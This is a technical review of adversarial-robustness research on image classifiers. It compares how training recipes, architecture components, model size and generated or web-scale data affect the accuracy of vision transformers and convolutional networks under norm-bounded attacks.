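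Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, dropped heavy augmentation. They worked mainly with XCiT, a relative of ViT that contains convolutions and whose attention mixes feature channels instead of patches. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they tried all 16 combinations of four heavy augmentations. Robust accuracy was 39.2% with none of them and 35.4% with all four.

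They then changed the training recipe one step at a time on the full ImageNet-1k dataset. With the usual transformer recipe, XCiT-S12 scored 28.7% under AutoAttack. Raising ε gradually over the first ten epochs brought the score to 29.4%, and switching to light data augmentation brought it to 38.8%. A tenfold increase in weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, brought it to 41.8%. The GELU ResNet-50 of Bai and colleagues had scored 35.5%, so changing only the training recipe moved XCiT-S12 from about seven points behind this convolutional network to about six points ahead.

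The recipe also helped other models:

| Model | How it mixes positions | Parameters | AutoAttack, usual recipe | AutoAttack, light recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolution | 29 million | training failed | 44.4% |
| XCiT-S12 | Channel attention and convolution | 26 million | 28.7% | 41.8% |
| DeiT-S | Attention among patches | 22 million | 32.7% | 37.9% |
| PoolFormer-M12 | Averaging of neighbouring patches | 22 million | 34.1% | 34.7% |

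The most robust small model in Debenedetti and colleagues' results is convolutional, although they present the results as a case for transformers. ConvNeXt, XCiT and DeiT kept the same robustness ranking when trained and tested with perturbations limited to an ℓ2 norm of 3. Debenedetti and colleagues say the recipe works because attacks of one or two steps find stronger perturbations for a model trained this way, so the model learns from harder examples.

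*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studied smaller datasets, where transformers are even harder to train. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255. Starting from weights pretrained on clean ImageNet images instead of random weights raised AutoAttack accuracy by about 16 points on average. Pretraining on the much larger ImageNet-21k brought no further gain. Without gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, ViT-B and DeiT-S ended at 10%, the accuracy of random guessing, while Swin-B was hardly affected.

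In their comparison, which family scored higher depended on the dataset. ResNet-50 beat a small Swin by 49.0% to 44.0% on CIFAR-10 but lost by 61.0% to 71.8% on Imagenette. Mo and colleagues suggest that transformers perform poorly on CIFAR-10's 32×32 images. The comparison isn't fully matched, because they trained the transformers with the new recipe but kept the default settings for the convolutional networks. On the full ImageNet dataset, Swin-B and a wide ResNet nearly tied, at 38.6% and 38.1%.

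Mo and colleagues found SGD better than AdamW for transformers, but Bai and colleagues blamed SGD for part of DeiT-S's poor result with the ResNet recipe. Mo and colleagues started from pretrained weights and Bai and colleagues from random ones, which may explain the disagreement. A recipe that looks best from one starting point can fail from another, so giving two architectures the same recipe doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

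### Pretrained starting weights and the convolutional stem

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) varied the training recipe and one component of the architecture together, comparing three small models. ConvNeXt-T reduces the resolution in stages, while ViT-S keeps the same grid of patches throughout. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S also keeps a constant grid but uses convolutions instead of attention.

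They changed only the stem, the first part of the network, which turns pixels into a grid of vectors, and left the later layers as they were. ViT has a patch stem: each 16×16 patch becomes one vector, so no pixel contributes to more than one. ConvNeXt does the same with 4×4 patches. A convolutional stem reaches the same grid size more gradually. For ViT and Isotropic ConvNeXt, it has four 3×3 convolutions that each move two positions at a time, shrinking the side of the image from 224 to 112, 56, 28 and finally 14. For ConvNeXt, two such convolutions take it from 224 to 56. Neighbouring 3×3 windows overlap, and a normalisation layer and a GELU follow each convolution. The new stem adds about 8% to the computation of ViT-S and 3% to that of ConvNeXt-T.

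Singh and colleagues trained each model with both stems, using two attack steps per image, and then improved the recipe in three steps. They replaced random starting weights with weights from ordinary training on ImageNet-1k, added heavy augmentation, and lengthened adversarial training from 50 to 300 epochs. AutoAttack accuracy changed as follows:

| Model and stem | Random weights, light augmentation | Pretrained weights | Heavy augmentation added | 300 epochs |
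|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, patch | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, patch | 31.7% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional | 33.5% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| ViT-S, patch | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S, convolutional | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

Earlier groups had so much trouble with heavy augmentation because they started from random weights. ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation failed to train from random weights here too, but it trained normally from pretrained weights and gained about five points. The two models with a constant grid gained almost nothing from augmentation until they were trained for longer.

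Which family is more robust can depend on the training recipe, so a result from one recipe may not hold under another. With convolutional stems, pretrained weights and light augmentation, ViT-S beats ConvNeXt-T by 44.3% to 42.2%. With heavy augmentation instead, ConvNeXt-T leads by 47.5% to 44.0%.

More compute alone doesn't explain these gains. Not counting ordinary pretraining, ConvNeXt-T with its original patch stem reached 46.5% after 50 epochs with fewer passes through the network per image than Debenedetti and colleagues used to reach 44.4%. A stronger training attack isn't the main reason either, since training with one attack step instead of two lowered the convolutional-stem version's score by only 1.1 points.

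When Singh and colleagues raised weight decay to 0.5, the value used in the light recipe, ViT-S with a convolutional stem fell from 44.0% to 37.2%, and ConvNeXt-T from 47.5% to 27.5%. Debenedetti and colleagues had suggested that strong weight decay helped in their recipe because they had removed heavy augmentation. If so, using both would restrict the model too much.

Increasing the perturbation limit to 8/255 left the order unchanged. After 25 more epochs of training at that limit, ConvNeXt-T scored 29.6% and ViT-S 28.2%, both with convolutional stems. Under the usual limit, both models scored about one point higher on 288×288 images, which were larger than those they had trained on, with ConvNeXt-T at 50.8% and ViT-S at 49.3%.

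### Robustness to unseen attacks

Models that tie under ℓ∞ can differ greatly under other norms. Singh and colleagues also tested the two models that had tied in the experiment by Bai and colleagues. Under an ℓ2 limit of 2, DeiT-S kept 41.4% accuracy and the GELU ResNet-50 kept 18.2%. Under an ℓ1 limit of 75, they kept 21.8% and 3.9%, respectively. Both models had trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations, so the transformer's robustness carried over much better to types of attack not used in training.

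The stem accounts for much of this kind of robustness. The six models of Singh and colleagues, which also trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations, had these accuracies at the start and end of the recipe changes:

| Model and stem | ℓ2, first recipe | ℓ2, final recipe | ℓ1, first recipe | ℓ1, final recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, patch | 28.9% | 38.0% | 8.8% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional | 40.2% | 48.4% | 18.6% | 24.5% |
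| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, patch | 20.8% | 36.6% | 4.0% | 14.9% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional | 40.0% | 49.2% | 23.8% | 27.9% |
| ViT-S, patch | 35.5% | 37.5% | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S, convolutional | 39.2% | 50.4% | 20.4% | 26.7% |

With the final recipe, the convolutional stem adds 10 to 13 points under ℓ2 and ℓ1 but only 1 to 4 under ℓ∞. Singh and colleagues call the reason an open question. In a series of ConvNeXt stems with two convolutions, shrinking the first kernel from 7×7 to 5×5 and then 3×3 raised ℓ2 accuracy from 38.8% to 44.2% and 47.8%. But when they properly pretrained the 5×5 and 3×3 versions, the difference between them almost vanished. The stem's benefit also varies with the rest of the network. On InternImage, a newer convolutional model that already has a convolutional stem, switching to a patch stem lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points under ℓ2 and 1.4 under ℓ1.

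Among larger models trained for 250 epochs with convolutional stems, ConvNeXt-B scored 56.1% under ℓ∞, against 54.7% for ViT-B, but ViT-B led by 56.3% to 49.1% under ℓ2 and by 32.1% to 23.3% under ℓ1. This pattern is less clear at smaller sizes, where ViT-S led ConvNeXt-T by only about two points under ℓ2 and ℓ1, and the medium-sized models were level under ℓ2. ConvNeXt is the better choice if the attacker will use ℓ∞ perturbations, and the large ViT if the type of perturbation is unknown.

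Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, found a similar split across 20 architectures on CIFAR-10. This is a different group from the one that designed ConvNeXt. They trained every model on ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, with the same optimiser, augmentation and number of epochs, and then attacked it with ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.5 and ℓ1 perturbations of up to 40. A selection of the models shows the range:

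| Model | Type | ℓ∞, AutoAttack | ℓ2, PGD | ℓ1, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | Attention-based | 38.2% | 35.8% | 46.1% |
| CoAtNet | Hybrid | 39.9% | 33.8% | 42.3% |
| ViT | Attention-based | 38.0% | 30.9% | 39.3% |
| MLP-Mixer | Neither | 31.8% | 29.3% | 36.5% |
| VGG | Convolutional | 41.7% | 26.8% | 31.5% |
| Swin | Attention-based | 41.3% | 26.6% | 30.5% |
| ResNet | Convolutional | 45.4% | 17.5% | 15.9% |
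| CvT | Hybrid | 33.7% | 12.8% | 9.3% |

ResNets lead under ℓ∞ and do badly under the other norms, while PVTv2 and ViT do the reverse. Liu and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to sparser weights in their attention layers, but several models don't fit the pattern. VGG, a plain convolutional network from 2014, matches Swin. MLP-Mixer does nearly as well as ViT on unseen attacks without any attention, and CvT does worse than ResNet despite having it. The models also range from under one million to 56 million parameters, and the ℓ2 and ℓ1 figures come from PGD alone, so they may overstate some models' robustness.

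Patch size mattered more than the presence of attention. When Liu and colleagues reduced PVTv2's patches from 4×4 pixels to single pixels, its ℓ∞ accuracy rose from 38.2% to 46.6%, slightly above ResNet's, but its ℓ2 accuracy fell from 35.8% to 23.5% and its ℓ1 accuracy from 46.1% to 24.8%. These results resembled a convolutional network's, even though PVTv2 kept its attention layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that small patches make the model rely on more localized patterns, which fit the training attack closely but transfer poorly to other attacks.

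This does not contradict the benefit of small kernels in the ConvNeXt stem, because smaller patches give the later layers a finer grid, while the convolutional stem changes only how the network computes a grid of the same size.

### Depth, width, stem and activation in convolutional networks

If a ResNet can become much more robust without attention, a comparison between a ResNet and a transformer is weak evidence about the effect of attention. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how large this gain could be by changing one part of ResNet-50 at a time while keeping the model at about 26 million parameters.

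They began with the shape of the network. A ResNet consists of n stages, and stage i has Dᵢ blocks (its depth) and Wᵢ channels (its width). Their width–depth ratio averages Wᵢ/Dᵢ over all stages except the last:

WD = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ Wᵢ/Dᵢ, for i = 1 to n − 1

The first three stages of ResNet-50 have 3, 4 and 6 blocks and 64, 128 and 256 channels, so the ratio of channels to blocks averages 32. Peng and colleagues trained networks with randomly chosen shapes and found that the most robust had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, which makes them deeper and narrower than ResNet-50. Their own version has 5, 8 and 13 blocks with 36, 72 and 140 channels, for a ratio of about 9.

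They then made three more changes, and measured accuracy under ten-step PGD after a fast form of adversarial training:

| Change, added to those above it | Clean accuracy | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 56.1% | 30.6% |
| Deeper and narrower stages | 57.9% | 33.9% |
| Wider convolutional stem that shrinks the image later | 58.0% | 34.9% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation blocks | 60.2% | 36.4% |
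| SiLU, a smooth activation, instead of ReLU | 62.0% | 39.7% |

A squeeze-and-excitation block averages each channel over the whole image and uses the averages to weight the channels. Like attention, its weighting depends on the image, but it doesn't compare one patch with another. Earlier work on CIFAR-10 found that these blocks reduced robustness. Peng and colleagues traced this to a setting that makes the block's internal layer too small.

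With full adversarial training, the four changes raised AutoAttack accuracy on ImageNet from 35.0% to 44.1%. This is about the same as the 44.0% that Singh and colleagues reached with ViT-S and its original patch stem, although the recipes differed. The gains on CIFAR-10 were much smaller, at 0.3 to 3.5 points.

In these experiments, changing only the activation from ReLU to GELU or SiLU raised ResNet-50's PGD accuracy by 2.5 or 3.5 points, respectively. In the study by Bai and colleagues, GELU raised it by nearly seven points under the same number of PGD steps. The ReLU ResNet-50 in that study was unusually weak, scoring 26.4% under AutoAttack. Peng and colleagues' ReLU version scored 35.0%, and another group's scored 33.2% when Singh and colleagues tested it. DeiT-S's 35.5% would have been only a small lead over either of these ReLU models.

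The stem results agree with those of Singh and colleagues. With the rest of ResNet-50 unchanged, separate 4×4 patches gave 31.7% accuracy under PGD, and overlapping the patches as much as possible raised this to 33.2%. But components that help or hurt in one network may not do so in another. Reducing the activation functions per block from three to one lowered ResNet-50's average PGD accuracy to 24.8%, yet ConvNeXt has only one per block and is among the most robust models of its size.

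### Recipe, components and attention compared

Comparing the six models of Singh and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much the training recipe and the architecture each contribute to differences in ℓ∞ robustness. Improving the recipe added 11.5 to 13.7 points, depending on the model. Replacing the patch stem with a convolutional one added 0.9 points to ConvNeXt-T, 1.7 to Isotropic ConvNeXt-S and 4.1 to ViT-S. Shrinking the grid in stages also seems to matter, since ConvNeXt-T is about four points more robust than Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, though it is also somewhat larger. ConvNeXt-T's final lead over ViT-S was 4.6 points with patch stems and 1.4 with convolutional stems, small enough that a difference in recipe could easily produce or hide it.

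The closest test of attention itself compares ViT-S with Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, because they have the same layout and nearly the same size. With patch stems and the final recipe, they are within one point of each other under all three norms. With convolutional stems, ViT-S is 2.2 points better under ℓ∞ and 1.2 better under ℓ2, but 1.2 worse under ℓ1. Each figure comes from 5,000 images and has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so most of these differences are too small to interpret. Attention makes a large difference only with random starting weights and patch stems, where ViT-S is 14.7 points better under ℓ2 and 11.1 better under ℓ1, and switching to a convolutional stem is enough to remove that advantage.

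Two other comparisons suggest a small benefit from attention. Liu and colleagues built versions of CoAtNet with attention or convolution in each of the last three stages. The version with attention in all three beat the version with convolution in all three by 1.7 points under ℓ∞, 2.9 under ℓ2 and 1.5 under ℓ1. However, a version with a single attention stage did worse than the one with none. Singh and colleagues also tested a Swin-B and a ConvNeXt-B from another group, both trained for 300 epochs with three attack steps. The main difference between them is that Swin-B uses attention and ConvNeXt-B uses convolution. Swin-B was 0.3 points better under ℓ∞ and about three points better under ℓ2 and ℓ1.

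On this evidence, attention adds zero to two points of accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, and perhaps three under attacks the model hasn't trained on. ViT-B leads ConvNeXt-B by more under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, seven to nine points, but those models differ in layout as well as in attention. Singh and colleagues trained no isotropic ConvNeXt of that size, so their results don't show whether a constant grid would produce the same lead without attention.

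## Model size and data volume in adversarial training

In matched experiments, switching between convolution and attention usually changes ℓ∞ robustness by only a few points. Larger models and more training images have brought much bigger gains. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks raised the record robust accuracy from about 60% in 2020 to 74% in 2024. On ImageNet, vision transformers trained on more than a billion images raised the record from 60% to 71%. The largest experiments on each dataset used only one type of architecture, so they don't show which type gains more from scale.

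### Extra photographs and generated images on CIFAR-10

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained more than 150 models, mostly against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They used WideResNets (WRNs), which are ResNets with more channels per layer. A WRN-70-16 has 70 layers and 16 times the standard width.

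CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so "Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples" added 500,000 photographs from a web collection, labeled by an ordinary classifier. This raised the robust accuracy of its baseline WRN-28-10 from 50.8% to 58.4%. With the paper's final recipe and the extra photographs, moving from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, which has over seven times as many parameters, added only about three points. The deeper, narrower WRN-46-15 scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than WRN-28-20, which took about as long to train.

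Robust accuracy rose from 57.3% with 200,000 added photographs to 59.1% with 500,000, but was 58.9% with a million. Gowal and colleagues picked the photographs that a classifier scored highest for each class, so a larger set contains more images that fit the ten classes poorly.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, got around this shortage by generating images with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Their diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10, so they needed no new photographs. In the table below, the first three rows come from Gowal and colleagues and the rest from Wang, Pang and colleagues.

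| Model | Parameters | Extra images | Epochs | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | None | 200 | 57.2% |
| WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 500,000 photographs | 400 | 62.8% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 500,000 photographs | 400 | 65.9% |
| WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 1 million generated | 400 | 63.4% |
| WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 20 million generated | 2,400 | 67.3% |
| WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 50 million generated | 1,600 | 67.2% |
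| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 1 million generated | 400 | 65.5% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million generated | 2,000 | 70.7% |

The small network with 20 million generated images beat the large one with 1 million, but it also trained for six times as many epochs. An epoch here is 50,000 images, however large the collection. The small network did slightly better with 20 million images and 2,400 epochs than with 50 million and 1,600, so part of the apparent effect of data volume comes from training time. The effects of data volume and training time are hard to separate because long adversarial training on a small dataset leads to robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Wang, Pang and colleagues report that the generated images eliminated this problem, which makes longer training worthwhile.

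Image quality can make up for quantity. An earlier WRN-28-10 trained on 100 million images from an older diffusion model scored 63.4%, the same as the new WRN-28-10 trained on 1 million images from a newer diffusion model.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated the effects of size and data separately. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images, with very few repeats. They also varied image quality, which they measured by FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), a statistical distance between generated and real images. Lower values are better. They fitted this formula to the results:

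L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

Here L is the TRADES loss on the test set, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The fitted constants are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. The other two terms depend on image quality: B′ = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28 and E′ = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16. A second fit converts the loss into accuracy under 40-step PGD, which tends to be about one point higher than under AutoAttack:

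accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

Their best model, a WRN-94-16, has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images with an FID of about 1.7. The size term is 0.06, the data term 0.07 and E′ 0.56, which gives a predicted accuracy of about 74%. The model scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record, set by Wang, Pang and colleagues.

From there, the formula predicts slow progress. Doubling the parameters would add about 0.7 points and doubling the images about 0.8, and either change would double the training compute. Generated images with a perfect FID of zero would add about four points without increasing the model size or the number of images.

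As the compute budget rises, model size and data volume should grow at about the same rate, because α and β are nearly equal. The earlier record holder, a WRN-70-16, was too large for the amount of data it saw. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the earlier model. Peng and colleagues had gained only 0.4 points by redesigning the earlier model's architecture.

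This balance depends on image quality. Bartoldson and colleagues found that with the worst images they tested, most extra compute should go into a larger model, because poor images add less. The loss of a very small network, with 6 million parameters, stopped following the formula on large, high-quality datasets, so the researchers left such runs out of the main fit. Bubeck and Sellke proved a lower bound that also implies robust models need many parameters.

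### The plateau near 90% and the human test

If N and D grow without limit and FID falls to zero, only the constant 0.48 remains, which converts to an accuracy of 89.8%, the plateau that Bartoldson and colleagues predict. With the quality of their best generated images, the same formula levels off at about 84%. Another formula they fitted has a constant of 0.52, which puts the plateau at about 87%. All of these figures are extrapolations far beyond the models they trained. They estimate that reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end GPUs.

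To find out why accuracy might level off below 100%, the researchers asked three members of their team to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong. The three people classified about 64% correctly on average. Assuming they would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that some perturbations of 8/255 change what a 32×32 image shows. They counted an image as valid if at least two of four judges (the three people and GPT-4) named its original class, or if one person named it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, for example seeing a dog where the original showed a horse. Without the invalid images, the model's score rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

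The close match between the predicted plateau and the human score may be a coincidence. People also misclassified some of the 2,629 images before the attack, when their accuracy was about 25% higher, so the perturbations probably didn't cause a third or more of their errors. The attacks also targeted a model with 74% accuracy, and attacks on a stronger model would produce different images. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. The test shows that 100% is the wrong target at this ε, but a test of three colleagues is too small to establish the right one. The plateau also comes from WideResNets alone, so it may differ for attention-based models.

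### Web-scale adversarial training on ImageNet

Full-size ImageNet images make adversarial training far more expensive than on CIFAR-10. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, made it affordable for collections of more than a billion images with a method they call AdvXL. They worked out the savings on ViT-B/16:

1. They shrink each image from 224×224 to 112×112 for most of the training. This leaves a quarter of the patches and cuts the compute to a quarter. After fine-tuning, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 52.5%, compared with 54.5% for training at full size. Hiding three quarters of the patches saved as much but lowered accuracy to 49.3% at best.
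2. They use one attack step per image in this first stage instead of three. This halves its cost again and made no difference to the final robust accuracy.
3. They finish with a short second stage at full size with three attack steps. Without it, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.
4. For web images, which have captions but no class labels, they train the image network as in CLIP, but on attacked images and with an already trained text network that stays fixed.

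They estimate that training on 5.12 billion images at full size with strong attacks would have taken about 20 times as much compute as their method. With their method, they increased model size, data and training length in stages. They added the larger datasets in this table to ImageNet-1k. The counts of images seen cover only the first stage and include repeats.

| Model | Dataset | Images seen | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps |
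|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1k | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1k | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
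| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Larger models need more data to justify their size. Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H added only 0.2 points on ImageNet-1k but 2.2 on ImageNet-21k. More varied data also helps on its own. Training ViT-L on the same number of images, drawn from a collection ten times as large, added 1.4 points, and tripling the length of the first stage then added another 2.2. The last two rows change several things at once, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain comes from the number of distinct images.

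For the final comparison, Wang, Li and colleagues briefly trained the largest models on 336×336 images and tested them with AutoAttack at the usual ImageNet limits. All the models in the next table trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations, and the first four are from other groups.

| Model | Parameters | Dataset | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | ImageNet-1k | 58.5% | – | – |
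| Swin-L | 197 million | ImageNet-1k | 59.6% | – | – |
| ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem | 198 million | ImageNet-1k | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| The same model, tested at 320×320 | 198 million | ImageNet-1k | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | about 632 million | DataComp-1B | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| ViT-g/14 | 1,013 million | DataComp-1B | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

(The paper lists ViT-H/14 at 304 million parameters, which is the size of ViT-L. The figure here is that of the standard ViT-H.)

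ViT-g/14 beats the previous best by 11.4 points under ℓ∞, 14.2 under ℓ2 and 12.9 under ℓ1. It used about 12 times the compute of the earlier Swin-L. Moving from ViT-H to ViT-g contributes at most 1.2 points of the gain under each norm.

Testing the same ConvNeXt-L at 320×320 instead of 224×224 raised its ℓ2 accuracy by 9 points and its ℓ1 accuracy by nearly 12, probably in part because the attacker has to spread the same total change over twice as many pixels. The 320×320 row is therefore the fairest comparison for the new ViTs, which still lead it by a large margin.

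### Convolutional networks at web scale

Wang, Li and colleagues trained no convolutional network on DataComp-1B, so their best result can't show whether attention was necessary. Their only large-scale comparison of the families used LAION-400M:

| Dataset | Model | Parameters | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 52.5% |
| ImageNet-1k | ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 54.2% |
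| ImageNet-1k and LAION-400M | ViT-L/16 | about 304 million | 62.2% |
| ImageNet-1k and LAION-400M | ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 58.5% |

ConvNeXt leads at the base size and ViT at the large size. Wang, Li and colleagues took this as a reason to use ViT for their largest models. However, the two base models have almost the same number of parameters, while ViT-L has about 50% more than ConvNeXt-L, and the extra parameters could explain part of ViT-L's lead.

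Training on 112×112 images may also favour ViT. ConvNeXt reduces each side of the image by a factor of 32, which leaves only a 3×3 grid in the last stage, smaller than the network's 7×7 convolution kernels. ViT-L/16 keeps a 7×7 grid of patches in every layer. Swin shrinks the grid as ConvNeXt does, and it could not be trained effectively on images this small without changes to its design.

This recipe does not seem to have made ConvNeXt-L as robust as it could be. With 400 million extra images, the model reached 58.5% under PGD. The other group's ConvNeXt-L in the AutoAttack comparison, trained on ImageNet-1k alone at full image size, had the same score under that stronger attack. Either convolutional networks gain almost nothing from web-scale data, or the lower-compute method suits them badly. The second explanation is more likely, because WideResNets kept improving on CIFAR-10 with hundreds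 of millions of generated images.

When other groups trained ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L on ImageNet-1k with the same amount of compute, the two models' scores differed by 1.1 points, much less than the 11 points that ViT-g/14 gained from more parameters, data and training.

### Leaderboard records

The highest AutoAttack scores in these studies both date from 2024. On CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 scored 73.71% with 366 million parameters and 300 million distinct generated images. On ImageNet, ViT-g/14 scored 71.0% with about a billion parameters and 1.3 billion extra images. Both scores were records when published, but newer models may have surpassed them.

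RobustBench rankings, like attacks on released models, can't separate the effects of architecture, size, data and training method. An early version of its CIFAR-10 ranking for ℓ2 attacks placed a ResNet-18 above a WRN-28-10, with robust accuracies of 67.7% and 66.4%, although the WRN-28-10 is about three times as large. The two entries came from different papers with different training methods, so the comparison doesn't show whether smaller networks are more robust.

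The ranking's column for extra data records only whether a model used any, so it doesn't solve the problem. A WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images is listed as using no extra data, because its image generator was trained only on CIFAR-10. The ranking also depends on which models were entered. WideResNets dominate the CIFAR-10 records partly because each group built on the previous group's WideResNet recipe, and no attention-based model has been tuned as much on that dataset.

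### Recent work and the missing comparison

Some newer research looks for ways to improve robustness besides adding more images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal features as well as the images it generates. During adversarial training, the classifier also learns to match these features, which are partly robust. This improved results across several datasets and settings, which suggests that generated images alone don't pass on everything useful that a diffusion model has learned. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers datasets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images, but it studies models trained without adversarial training.

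No study appears to have varied family, size and data independently in large-scale adversarial training. Wang, Li and colleagues come closest. They trained five of the eight possible combinations of two families (ViT and ConvNeXt), two model sizes and two datasets, leaving out ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet-1k alone and both base models with LAION-400M. Without those three, we cannot tell whether ViT overtook ConvNeXt because of its size, the extra data, or a recipe that worked better for it.

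## Attacks on models pretrained with and without labels

Adversarial training at web scale is too expensive for most groups, so the backbones that engineers download were usually trained only on unperturbed images. Many were also trained without class labels. If that alone made their features harder to attack, engineers would gain robustness without adversarial training. Çağatan and colleagues tested this with eight released ResNet-50 backbones, all with 23.5 million parameters and trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images, but only one with the labels.

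The seven self-supervised methods differ mainly in how they stop the network from giving every image the same vector. SimCLR and MoCo v3 are contrastive, while DINO and BYOL use self-distillation. SwAV sorts images into clusters and trains the network to assign two views of an image to the same cluster. Barlow Twins and VICReg penalise features that duplicate each other. For ImageNet classification, each of these backbones is frozen and a linear layer is trained on top of it with labels, whereas the supervised model's backbone and classification layer were trained together.

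The tests used 18 image-specific attacks and 16 universal ones, including several versions of the same attack. Each attack column in the table shows the average accuracy over a group of attacks, and the relative drop is the share of clean accuracy lost on average.

| Pretraining | Clean accuracy | Image-specific attacks | Universal attacks | All attacks | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
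| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 34.0% | 47.8% | 40.5% | 46% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 32.9% | 45.8% | 38.9% | 48% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 33.1% | 41.3% | 37.0% | 48% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 33.1% | 40.2% | 36.5% | 49% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 26.6% | 38.3% | 32.1% | 53% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 27.3% | 41.9% | 34.2% | 55% |
| Supervised | 76.1% | 31.4% | 38.0% | 34.5% | 55% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 27.9% | 37.8% | 32.6% | 57% |

Four of the seven self-supervised methods that Çağatan and colleagues tested on ImageNet are clearly more robust than the supervised model, which is too few to support their claim that self-supervised models are "consistently" more robust. DINO ties with the supervised model and SwAV does worse. SimCLR has a smaller relative drop in accuracy, but only because its clean accuracy is lower, and it classifies fewer images correctly under attack than the supervised model does.

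### Attack strength and what the averages hide

The paper lists its ℓ∞ limits for FGSM and PGD as 0.25 and 1, without units. They must be in units of 1/255, because on a scale from 0 to 1 a limit of 1 would let the attacker replace the whole image. The larger limit is a quarter of the usual 4/255. The smaller is a sixteenth of the usual limit, and changes that small are lost when the image is saved to a file. The ℓ2 limit of 0.5 is also a quarter of the usual value.

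Even at these limits, the attacks vary so much in strength that the averages are hard to interpret:

| Attack | MoCo v3 | Supervised | DINO | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 76.1% | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| One pixel changed | 72.6% | 73.3% | 72.8% | 72.7% |
| TAP, designed to transfer between models | 73.7% | 69.0% | 73.8% | 75.1% |
| PGD, ε = 0.25 | 42.4% | 35.3% | 25.7% | 26.5% |
| PGD, ℓ2 limit of 0.5 | 4.8% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
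| PGD, ε = 1 | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| FG-UAP (universal) | 3.1% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.2% |

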